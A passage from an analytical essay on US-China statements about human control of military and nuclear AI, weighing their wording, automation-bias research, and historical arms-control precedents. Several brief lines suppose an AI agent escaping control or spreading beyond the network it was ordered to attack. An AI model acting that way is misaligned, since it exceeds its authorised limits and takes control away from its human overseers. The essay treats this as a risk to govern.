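This freedom also means that neither version has authority over the other. Treaties in two languages usually state which one prevails, or that both are equally valid. The September statements have no such rule, and their terms could come to mean different things. If a later US administration used "super intelligence" only for the most powerful systems, Beijing might classify a malfunctioning Chinese drone as an AI incident while Washington did not.

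### The case for staying informal

Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) gives four reasons why governments choose informal agreements over treaties. They may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, keep the freedom to renegotiate, or act quickly. One of his examples is the Cuban missile crisis, which Kennedy and Khrushchev settled through an exchange of messages, while the American side secretly promised to remove missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have taken too long and made that promise public.

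Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that when governments cannot foresee the consequences of an agreement, a vague or non-binding one lets them learn before they commit. It also limits their independence less, which matters most in security. But other governments have less reason to rely on it.

Both works mainly compare treaties with all less formal agreements. A joint statement is already informal, so some of their reasons explain why there is no treaty but not why there is no joint statement. For example, ratifying a treaty would require the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which any agreement with China on military AI would be unlikely to get, but a joint statement needs no vote.

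Lack of time could explain the outcome in September, when Chinese participants complained of having very little. It does not explain Lima, where the two sides spent nearly a year negotiating a one-sentence promise. Secrecy is also a poor explanation for those two results, because both governments publicized them. It could explain Shenzhen if the two sides wrote something down and kept it private, but nothing public suggests that they did.

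Flexibility and ease of exit best explain why the talks end without a joint text. The two governments have yet to decide what counts as an AI incident or what human involvement requires, and the technology will have changed by the time they do. With separate statements, each can adjust its interpretation without asking the other. Each can also drop a position by no longer repeating it, whereas abandoning a joint statement would mean disowning words it had signed. Lipson's point about visible pledges helps explain why the two sides stop short even of a joint statement, since separate readouts give opponents at home no common document to attack.

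Being easy to leave is also a weakness of a non-binding commitment, because each government can see that the other would lose little by abandoning it. A joint text would not make a promise binding, but a government that repeated its promise in one would find it harder to claim later that it had meant something else.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

Washington and Beijing have also had chances to join texts on military AI that other governments drafted. Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) each produced one.

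| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration of 20 principles | Declined | Declined |

None of the three texts is binding. The one from The Hague is the least demanding and mostly calls for dialogue and national strategies. The Seoul blueprint, which about 60 countries endorsed, calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That could include the software that warns a leader of an attack. China declined to endorse the blueprint and gave no detailed public reason. Two months later in Lima, it accepted a sentence that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may have objected to the scope of the Seoul text, or to signing a document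 whose language came from the American declaration of 2023. Its acceptance of the narrower Lima sentence suggests that scope mattered.

At A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a modest set of principles, according to Reuters, including Canada, Germany, France, Britain and South Korea. The principles affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and asked states to share information about their oversight where national security allowed. Dutch Defense Minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. Several delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe for the low number of signatures.

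The American position changed with the administration. The Biden administration wrote its own declaration and endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul. The United States turned down a similar list of principles under Trump, and nine months later in Geneva it argued against a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. China has been more consistent. It endorsed the mildest text and declined to endorse the two that followed, while telling the United Nations that it wanted standards with "broad consensus," in the words of its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

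Distrust between Washington and Beijing does not seem to be the only obstacle. Despite that distrust, both governments endorsed the same document at The Hague. At A Coruña the United States declined to sign 20 voluntary principles that some of its closest allies, including Britain and South Korea, had signed, although signing would have required no trust in China. Brekelmans's dilemma is partly a form of distrust, since American planners who refuse limits are thinking mainly of China, but they are thinking of Russia too. The Trump administration also objects to international rules for AI whoever proposes them. Better relations with Beijing would not remove that objection, so the administration would still have little reason to sign similar principles with China.

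## What the promises of human control require

The promise from Lima prohibits only letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. The promise from Shenzhen might prohibit a great deal or almost nothing, depending on which of Bessent's sentences one treats as its text.

### The nuclear sentence

According to the American account of their Lima meeting, Biden and Xi agreed that humans need to keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." The second standard is too loose to show that anyone has broken it.

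The Chinese account makes the same two points. 央视新闻's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a feature from the news service of the state broadcaster CCTV, repeats the first as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. This can mean that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the American sentence, or that the two countries stand by a decision that humans control the use of those weapons, which could include everything that happens after the order. The first reading is more natural alongside the American text, and the ambiguity is probably accidental. But the ambiguity may help explain why some Chinese experts paraphrase the promise so broadly.

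Even in English, "decision" is hard to define. Before a leader decides, sensors detect something, software or analysts interpret it, and staff prepare options. Afterwards, others authenticate the order, transmit it and launch the weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's decision.

The Lima wording also doesn't specify when the human has to decide. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to preserve its ability to retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. Once the leadership had switched it on, the system could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership. If a country removed the crew and let software complete the launch, its government could still argue that a human had made the decision months earlier, when the leader switched the system on. Most people would say this breaks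 the spirit of Lima, but the wording doesn't settle whether it is allowed.

### Three versions of Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen promise in three ways in one interview, which AsiaOne quotes at length. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes." He then said SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved." SI stands for "super intelligence," Trump's name for AI. He ordered the whole US government to adopt the name on 29 September, according to CCTV News.

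The first version is extremely broad. Rerouting a fuel truck is a military decision, and no army wants an officer to approve each one that software makes. The last version is narrow because it covers only the start of an operation. Under it, a general could order an air campaign and then let software choose every target.

The effect of the middle version depends on the definition of "autonomous." Under the Pentagon's definition, American forces could not, in a major action, use any weapon that chooses its own targets. Bessent probably did not mean to announce a restriction that severe, since Defense Secretary Hegseth had called earlier in the year for an "AI-first" fighting force in every domain of warfare. Under the much narrower definition in China's 2022 working paper, the promise would restrict very little.

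"Involved" is weaker than the human judgment required by the Pentagon directive or the human control required by the Lima sentence, because a technician who switches a system on is arguably involved in what it does. What counts as "major" depends on who is judging, since a drone strike on a patrol boat may seem minor to the navy that launched the drone but major to the one that lost a crew.

Bessent also used the words "it says that both sides agree," which could suggest that a written text exists. Neither government has published one, and he may have been speaking loosely. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

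### What Beijing has said since

Xinhua's English report of the Shenzhen meeting attributes the call for human control of AI to Xi and does not include it among the points the two sides agreed on. Yicai reported that Xi had made much the same call in Washington in September, so the remark is weak evidence of a new agreement about weapons.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint text that day that was an obvious place to repeat the Lima promise. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announces a dialogue among the three countries on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI or human control. Russia may be the reason, since Sullivan has written that it opposed similar language elsewhere.

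Chinese officials have had chances to comment on Bessent's account since his interview. On November 23, reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the summit with Putin, and he referred them to information already released (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026). Three days later a reporter asked the defense ministry (国防部, 2026) whether, after Shenzhen, China would welcome a visit by the American defense secretary. Spokesperson Chen Xi answered that China was willing to implement the "important consensus" of the two presidents, but didn't say whether that consensus includes anything about AI. As of early December, no known public Chinese statement had confirmed or denied Bessent's account.

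Beijing's silence is hard to interpret, because it has left an American claim unchallenged before. The White House said Xi had accepted the American use of "super intelligence." When a reporter asked about the term in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects" it, according to Xinhua, but did not say whether Xi had adopted it.

Xi may therefore have agreed to everything Bessent described, or he may have made a general remark about human control that the Americans took as a promise about military operations. The American comments at the Geneva conference that week make it more likely that the subject came up, but we can't tell from them what Xi said.

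### Which uses the promises cover

The table takes both promises at face value and assumes that Bessent described the second one accurately.

| Use of AI | Lima | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides to launch a nuclear weapon | Clearly covered | Clearly covered |
| Early-warning software reports a nuclear attack | Disputed: it informs the decision but does not make it | Disputed: a human may be involved only at the end |
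| Software ranks the options for nuclear retaliation | Disputed, for the same reason | Probably met if a person chooses |
| Software selects targets in a conventional air campaign | Clearly outside | Disputed: covered if each strike is a decision, outside if only the launch counts |
| An officer launches a drone swarm that picks its own targets | Clearly outside | Disputed: depends on "autonomous" and "major" |
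| A ship's defenses automatically shoot down incoming missiles | Clearly outside | Disputed: a military decision, but probably not a major one |
| An AI agent attacks a power grid through its computers | Clearly outside | Disputed: "military action" may not include cyberattacks |
| An AI agent disrupts the other side's nuclear command network | Outside: the promise concerns each country's own decisions | Disputed, for the same reason |
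| Software handles payroll | Clearly outside | Outside, unless "any military decisions" means exactly that |

Militaries care about most of the disputed cases. The Shenzhen promise doesn't obviously settle the two that CNAS raised, the misdirected cyberattack and the colliding drone ships. An AI agent that a human ordered to break into one network may spread to another by itself, and each government can say afterwards that a human was involved. Drone ships can collide without any decision to attack.

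Reading the broadest version literally would also be unwise, as the ship's defenses show. A sailor may have seconds to react to an incoming missile, and requiring approval for each shot could get the crew killed. A workable rule would have to distinguish firing at a missile from firing at people. The Pentagon's exemption for such defenses makes that distinction, but none of Bessent's three versions do.

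### An illustration: six minutes to approve

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Suppose that a commander with authority over nuclear weapons has the same six minutes and an AI warning system.

The system combines satellite and radar data and reports twelve missiles heading for the country's silos. It rates an attack as almost certain and recommends launching before the silos are lost. Two weaker options appear lower on the screen. Duty officers spend two minutes checking that the equipment works, and the commander spends two more getting connected and hearing a briefing based on the system's summary. The raw sensor data is available, but nobody could go through it in the two minutes that remain. The commander approves the recommended strike.

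This satisfies the wording of both promises, because a human made the decision and could have refused. But the software had determined what looked like a missile, how certain the warning sounded and which response came first. It had also recommended a launch before the silos were lost, which made waiting look like a defeat. If the warning was false, the two countries could end up in a nuclear war without either having broken its promise.

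The commander may also misunderstand what the system's good record means. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 100,000 and the system never misses one, but it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days it will report about eleven attacks, only one of them real. The system is right on 99.99 percent of days, yet each alarm has only about a 9 percent chance of being true. That chance is higher during a crisis, when a real attack is more likely, but people are also more likely to believe a false alarm then.

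The traditional protection is to confirm a warning with a second kind of sensor, such as ground radar after a satellite warning. But if the same AI model interprets data from both, one mistake could look like two independent confirmations, a risk neither promise addresses.

### How far people defer to machines

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond when a machine disagrees with them. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. Participants still changed their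 answers roughly two-thirds of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time and their final ones about half the time.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew most. Training could therefore increase overreliance at first, if it gives officers enough familiarity to trust a system but not enough to recognize its mistakes.

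Neither study reproduces a nuclear decision. The participants were mostly members of the public, and no lives depended on their choices. An experienced commander might be more skeptical, or might defer more because the consequences of ignoring a real attack would be so severe.

People do sometimes overrule a machine. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. He doubted it because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launch.

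In a more recent case, according to a CNN report that CCTV News retold, American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer checked the report again and discovered that an analyst had written it with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Humans were involved throughout, from the analyst to the boarding party, but the operation nearly went ahead before the officer's check stopped it. Until then, it seems, the people preparing to act had not known that AI had contributed to the report.

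### What the promises added

The United States already had a broader nuclear policy than the one it accepted in Lima. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That promise plausibly covers the warning software in the six-minute case, since a warning informs the decision, though a human in the loop may still defer to the warning. The Trump administration repeated the policy in 2026.

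Congress addressed human control five weeks after the Lima meeting, in the defense authorization law for 2025. The law states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. It also covers validating messages from commanders, a step that the Lima promise leaves out. But it is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. A tougher bill from 2023, which had not become law by the time of the Lima meeting, would have barred spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

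Britain said in June 2022 that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used. The word "political" implies that an officer's approval is not enough. Yet British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, so Britain accepts that a human may decide in advance. In a paper that summer for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

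Before Lima, China had made no comparable public statement. Its 2021 paper did not name nuclear weapons, and its long-standing promise never to use nuclear weapons first covers when it would use them but not who or what would decide. The Lima statement therefore added more to China's public position than to America's. It also matters more than it would have a generation ago, when China kept its nuclear forces at low readiness. According to the Pentagon's annual reports, China is now building the ability to launch on warning of an attack, which would put its leaders under the same time pressure as American ones.

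The Shenzhen outcome could add more, because the only sentence from Lima on other military uses of AI was a call for prudence. But both governments had already called for some human role in the use of force. If Bessent's account is right, the two presidents have accepted that idea together for the first time.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which called for keeping these systems under human control. More than 110 countries voted in favor, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. US policy already required human control, so the American vote seems to reflect the administration's general dislike of international texts on AI more than opposition to human control.

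### A starting text for experts

Supporters of the promises can accept most of these criticisms. A short sentence approved by both leaders lets officials discuss a subject they would otherwise avoid, and CNAS hopes to use the Lima promise this way. If Biden and Xi had tried to define "decision" in Lima, they might have failed to agree on any promise.

The statement that a nuclear war cannot be won shows that such a text can help negotiators but has limited effect. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev issued it in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The statement gave negotiators on both sides a stated aim to work from, though it did not produce the treaty. Russia repeated it in January 2022, less than two months before invading Ukraine and hinting at nuclear use. The statement still required no specific action when Xinhua published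 it again in November 2026, 41 years after it was first issued.

Experts could make the Lima promise more demanding without asking either country to reveal its launch procedures. They could start by considering whether a leader must be told which parts of a warning came from AI, and whether the leader must also receive a second assessment from people who have not seen the first system's conclusion. A second assessment could give the leader separate evidence to weigh against the alarm, which Petrov had but the commander in the six-minute case lacked.

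Experts can debate what the Lima sentence means because both governments published it. They cannot yet do the same with the Shenzhen promise, because Bessent has stated it in three different sentences and Chinese experts have no military promise made by their own government at Shenzhen to interpret.

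## Whether promises change conduct when nobody enforces them

Even if American and Chinese experts agreed on exactly what the promises from Lima and Shenzhen require, no court would hear a complaint that either government had broken them, and no third country is strong enough to punish the United States or China. Whether the promises would still affect what the two militaries do depends largely on what each government could gain by breaking them.

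### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. In the first, called a coordination game, two ships meet head-on in a channel. If both captains turn right, they pass safely, but if only one does, they collide. Once they have agreed to turn right, each captain has a reason to keep the promise even if nobody enforces it, because breaking it would wreck both ships.

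The second model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Dutch Defense Minister Ruben Brekelmans invoked at A Coruña. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two governments promise to keep a human in charge of a weapon that works faster without one. The table uses invented numbers to show what one government gets in each round, which might last a year.

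| | The other side keeps its promise | The other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps its promise | 3 | 0 |
| This side cheats | 5 | 1 |

If the governments play only once, both cheat and get 1 each. If they play repeatedly, the prospect of losing the other side's cooperation can deter them from cheating. Let p be the chance that the other side detects cheating in a given round. Once cheating is detected, both sides cheat forever. Let w be the weight a government puts on a payoff in the next round, compared with the same payoff now.

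1. Cheating an honest partner pays 5 instead of 3, an immediate gain of 2.
2. A government that gets caught receives 1 instead of 3 in every later round. With later rounds weighted by w, that loss is 2w + 2w² + 2w³ and so on, which adds up to 2w/(1 − w).
3. The other side catches the cheating only with probability p, so the expected loss is p × 2w/(1 − w).
4. Restraint pays when the expected loss is at least 2. Dividing both sides by 2 and rearranging gives pw ≥ 1 − w, or w ≥ 1/(1 + p).

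A government that plans to cheat in every round faces the same comparison each time, so the threshold stays the same. If detection is certain, restraint is worthwhile for a government that values next year at least half as much as this one (w ≥ 0.5). If the chance of detection is one in ten, w must be at least about 0.91.

The weight w depends on how likely the arrangement is to survive, as well as on patience. If there is a one-in-four chance each year that a new president or a quarrel over Taiwan will end it anyway, w cannot exceed 0.75, and restraint requires at least a one-in-three chance of detection.

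The formula assumes that the payoffs never change, that nobody knows which round will be the last, and that cheating is discovered in the same round or never. It also assumes that a government can't tell from its own results that the other side has cheated. This last assumption is realistic for military software, whose advantage might show only in a war. Permanent retaliation is the harshest response available, so governments that expect to resume talks after a breach would need a higher w.

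The formula also leaves out false alarms, which could badly damage cooperation. Let f be the chance that cooperation breaks down after a round in which both sides kept their promise, and let p now be the chance that it breaks down after one side cheated. The threshold becomes 1/(1 + p − 2f). If p is 0.1 and f is 0.05, the threshold is 1, and even a very patient government would cheat.

More ambitious promises are harder to sustain because they usually increase the gain from cheating. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) modelled two countries with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation was enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

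In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise with no outside enforcer still needs a penalty for breaking it, which the other side has to impose by ending its own restraint.

### Which game each military use resembles

Each of the four main military uses of AI includes some promises of both kinds.

| Use of AI | Promises that neither side gains much by breaking | Promises that tempt each side to cheat |
|---|---|---|
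| Nuclear command and control | A human decides whether to launch | Limits on software that speeds up warnings and ranks responses |
| Autonomous weapons | Common signals and rules of passage for drone ships | A human approves every strike |
| Decision support | Each military tests its own software for dangerous errors | Limits on how many targets software may propose, or how fast |
| Cyber operations | Warning the other side about an AI agent that has escaped control | No use of AI agents to break into the other side's networks |

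Human control of nuclear launches is even easier to sustain than a rule of the road at sea, which captains follow only because they expect other captains to do the same. A government has reason to keep a human in charge of its nuclear weapons even if its rival does not, unless it expects a first strike to kill its leaders before they can respond, as Soviet planners did when they built Perimeter.

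Some of the other entries are less secure than they look. Faulty software harms the army that uses it, but testing takes time, and commanders in a hurry may skip it. A government whose AI agent has escaped may prefer to hide the escape to avoid embarrassment.

The Lima promise and the AI incident channel both belong in the middle column. Read broadly, the Shenzhen promise extends into the right-hand column, where restraint depends on finding ways to raise p for software that each military keeps secret.

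### The 1972 rules for warships

During the 1960s, Soviet spy trawlers cut across the bows of American aircraft carriers, and Soviet bombers flew low past them. In May 1968 one bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several passes near the carrier Essex, killing its entire crew. These encounters were a game of chicken, in which each captain wanted the other to give way but a collision was the worst result for both.

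The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. It was legally binding but had no outside enforcer. According to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012), captains who shadow a ship must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects toward a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics overhead. Under the agreement, the two navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés in each capital and meet every year to review how it is working, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

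Pedrozo, a former legal adviser to American forces in the Pacific, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The figures come from an article by a retired admiral and are hard to reconcile with a 1972 study that listed only 79 cases in six years. Winkler (2017), in *Russian Spy Ship Off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories*, thinks the study probably captured a fraction of the total, since many reports never reached senior commanders. Incidents very likely did become rarer, but the size of the fall is uncertain. In 1985 John Lehman, the navy secretary, said they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

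The agreement faced its first serious test in October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and partly credits the agreement.

Other changes could explain some of the improvement. American forces were leaving Vietnam, and the carriers there had been a favorite target of Soviet trawlers. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also unusually good in 1972 and 1973. But good relations can't explain the two forces' conduct in the 1980s, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and shot down a Korean airliner. They still behaved correctly and professionally, with small exceptions, according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*.

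Both navies also changed specific practices after complaints. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) quotes Lehman on how this worked in 1983. When the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at an annual meeting, "those practices stopped." The Soviets objected to the way American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. This is better evidence than the annual totals because it links particular changes to particular complaints. But it comes mostly from American officers, so the Soviet navy's reasons are less well documented.

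The agreement worked less well where the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ships in Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. The United States had sent its ships to assert a right of passage, and the agreement's rules covered only the high seas. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* offers a more skeptical Chinese view of the whole agreement, based on American records of the negotiations. It concludes that each government wanted to reduce incidents in the way that best suited its strategy, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension.

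Even on that view, confrontation with fewer collisions is an improvement. Breaches of the agreement were also much easier to detect and answer than breaches of most promises about AI would be. A captain knows at once when another ship cuts across the bow, so p was close to 1, and the victim could respond in kind the next day. Rules for encounters between drone ships could share this advantage, but a rule about targeting software inside a headquarters could not, because the other side would never see the breach.

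### The parallel nuclear pledges of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Koch (2018), who was the director for arms control on Bush's National Security Council, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal" in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, meaning that the United States would act on its own and challenge the Soviet Union to take comparable steps.

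Bush announced the plan without negotiating it. According to Koch, Moscow and the closest American allies learned of it only hours before the speech, and only its proposals for talks and for a treaty that became START II depended on a Soviet response. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, answered on 5 October with similar pledges. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further steps on consecutive days in January 1992.

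The first results came within a day of Bush's speech. Koch's earlier case study, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012), describes crews at all 11 American bomber bases taxiing their aircraft away from the alert areas on 28 September. By evening, for the first time in more than 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, but that period begins before the speech, and the United States retired some of the weapons for other reasons.

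It is unclear whether the pledges caused the cuts or only announced them, because Bush was giving up some weapons that senior officials already considered useless or worse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, describes a study by the American Joint Staff that recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and troublesome, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s.

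But Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary of defense for policy, and his staff strongly opposed the recommendation on artillery shells. The attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 seems to have changed Bush's mind. It raised the danger that Soviet weapons would end up in the wrong hands, and Bush could do little about those weapons except persuade Moscow to withdraw them. American cuts gave Gorbachev a reason to act.

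Gorbachev's response is the better evidence that a pledge can change what the other side does. It came eight days after Bush's speech, which is very fast for such large cuts. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons to collect small nuclear weapons as their country broke up, so Bush may have sped up a decision they would have reached anyway.

The pledges did not provide for inspections. American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its promises. Russia disagreed, and neither side could prove its case in public. The dispute mattered less to the United States than it would have in a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States had gained from its own cuts regardless of what Russia did. The closest parallel for AI would be for each military to announce that it was giving up a use its own officers distrusted, and to invite the other to do the same.

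### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

The third case, between the United States and China, comes closest to a true prisoner's dilemma. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack into companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The promise was non-binding and left both countries free to spy on each other's governments and armed forces.

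*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, is the main study of what followed. It covers 72 groups of hackers that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye counted 262 cases in which they broke into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that such break-ins had fallen by 90 percent in the two years to mid-2016. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

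The promise probably doesn't explain the whole decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and by late summer newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. The steepest drop came that summer, before the promise, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV.

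FireEye credits this American pressure, along with public exposure of Chinese hacking and Xi's reorganization of the armed forces. Xi was centralizing cyber operations and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which would have reduced freelance theft even without foreign pressure. FireEye calls the promise "one point" among changes that had been under way for years.

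China made this promise while facing a credible threat of sanctions, so the case is weak evidence that promises change conduct without enforcement. The promise may still have mattered as part of a bargain, by specifying what Beijing had to stop doing to avoid sanctions.

The measurements also have problems. FireEye could see only some networks, depending on its customers, and hackers who had become more careful would have appeared to have stopped. The blog emptywheel noted that the report did not show where the decline had occurred, and that companies might later discover break-ins that had begun months or years earlier. Such operations can last for years. In one of FireEye's own cases, a group entered an American software company's network in 2012, returned in 2014 and was back in early 2016.

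FireEye also found 13 groups that broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise, but these break-ins did not necessarily violate it. Some of the hackers were after navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, and nobody could tell which use was intended without knowing where the data ended up. The p in the formula is the chance of proving a breach, which can be much lower than the chance of noticing a break-in. Promises about military AI would have the same weakness if they depended on an operation's purpose or on whether it was "major."

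In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies, and American officials said the campaign violated China's 2015 promise. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Washington had cited cyber theft among its reasons for the first tariffs. If Beijing expected penalties whatever it did, it had little reason left to hold back. That would fit the formula, but there is no public evidence of how Chinese leaders reasoned.

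### How a promise can work without a penalty

The two games treat each government as a single player. In practice, people within a government disagree, and a promise gives some of them a new argument.

In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the 1972 agreement eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan four months earlier, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review that the agreement had established. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could then claim the agreement had lapsed, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. Cifrino won the argument, and the delegation went to Moscow, where it skipped the more lavish parties but discussed the incidents.

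Soviet officers had a similar stake in the agreement. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes an American delegate, Edward Melanson, who thought the Soviet navy valued it because it set the service apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces. No other service dealt directly with its American counterpart. The admirals therefore had a reason, unrelated to American retaliation, to make their captains comply. No Chinese officer is known to have a comparable stake in the AI dialogue, since neither military is known to take part in it.

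A promise can also give states a standard to cite when they protest. After the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in September 1983, its navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the 1972 agreement. As Admiral Sylvester Foley told the story, they said that if the agreement meant anything, "cut it out," and the Soviets did. Without the agreement, the Americans could still have complained, but the two sides would have argued about whether the Soviet ships had done anything wrong. This works only if the standard is clear. A protest that an American or Chinese operation was "major" and lacked human involvement would start an argument about what counts as major and what counts as human involvement.

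Governments can also build on a promise. The first annual review of the 1972 agreement produced a protocol banning simulated attacks on civilian ships. Other countries then copied the agreement, and Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, note that the number of such arrangements grew over time. Norway kept its own version in force when it suspended most military cooperation with Russia in 2014, according to SIPRI (2019). Two months after Obama and Xi made their promise on cyber theft, G20 leaders adopted nearly the same language.

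None of this guarantees restraint. An official with a good argument can still be overruled, and governments can copy a rule that few of them follow. These effects also depend on people knowing what was promised. The lack of an agreed text from Shenzhen is therefore a practical problem, because an officer in Beijing can't cite Bessent's television interview to argue against a general who wants faster weapons.

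### Did they promise only what they already meant to do?

Governments keep most of their agreements, even without much enforcement. Some scholars conclude from this record that penalties matter little, and Downs and colleagues call them the "managerial school". The school's best-known members, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, think that most breaches result from vague terms, limited capacity or changing circumstances, and that consultation and openness deal with them better than punishment does.

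Downs and colleagues object that the record is misleading because governments choose which promises to make. They compare relying on it to judging school orchestras by how many mistakes they make. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise prefer agreements they can keep without much effort. The important measure is an agreement's "depth," meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done.

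They find that much of Cold War arms control required little change in conduct. SALT II, an American–Soviet agreement of 1979, allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both militaries had planned. States violated the more demanding Washington naval treaty of 1922 far more often. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American carriers displaced about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Trade agreements acquired stronger penalties as they became more ambitious.

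Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to their argument, since the last big Cold War treaties made deep cuts with no provisions for enforcement. They reply that these cuts may be less deep than they look, because they are measured against the plans of a Soviet government that was collapsing. The same doubt applies to the pledges of 1991.

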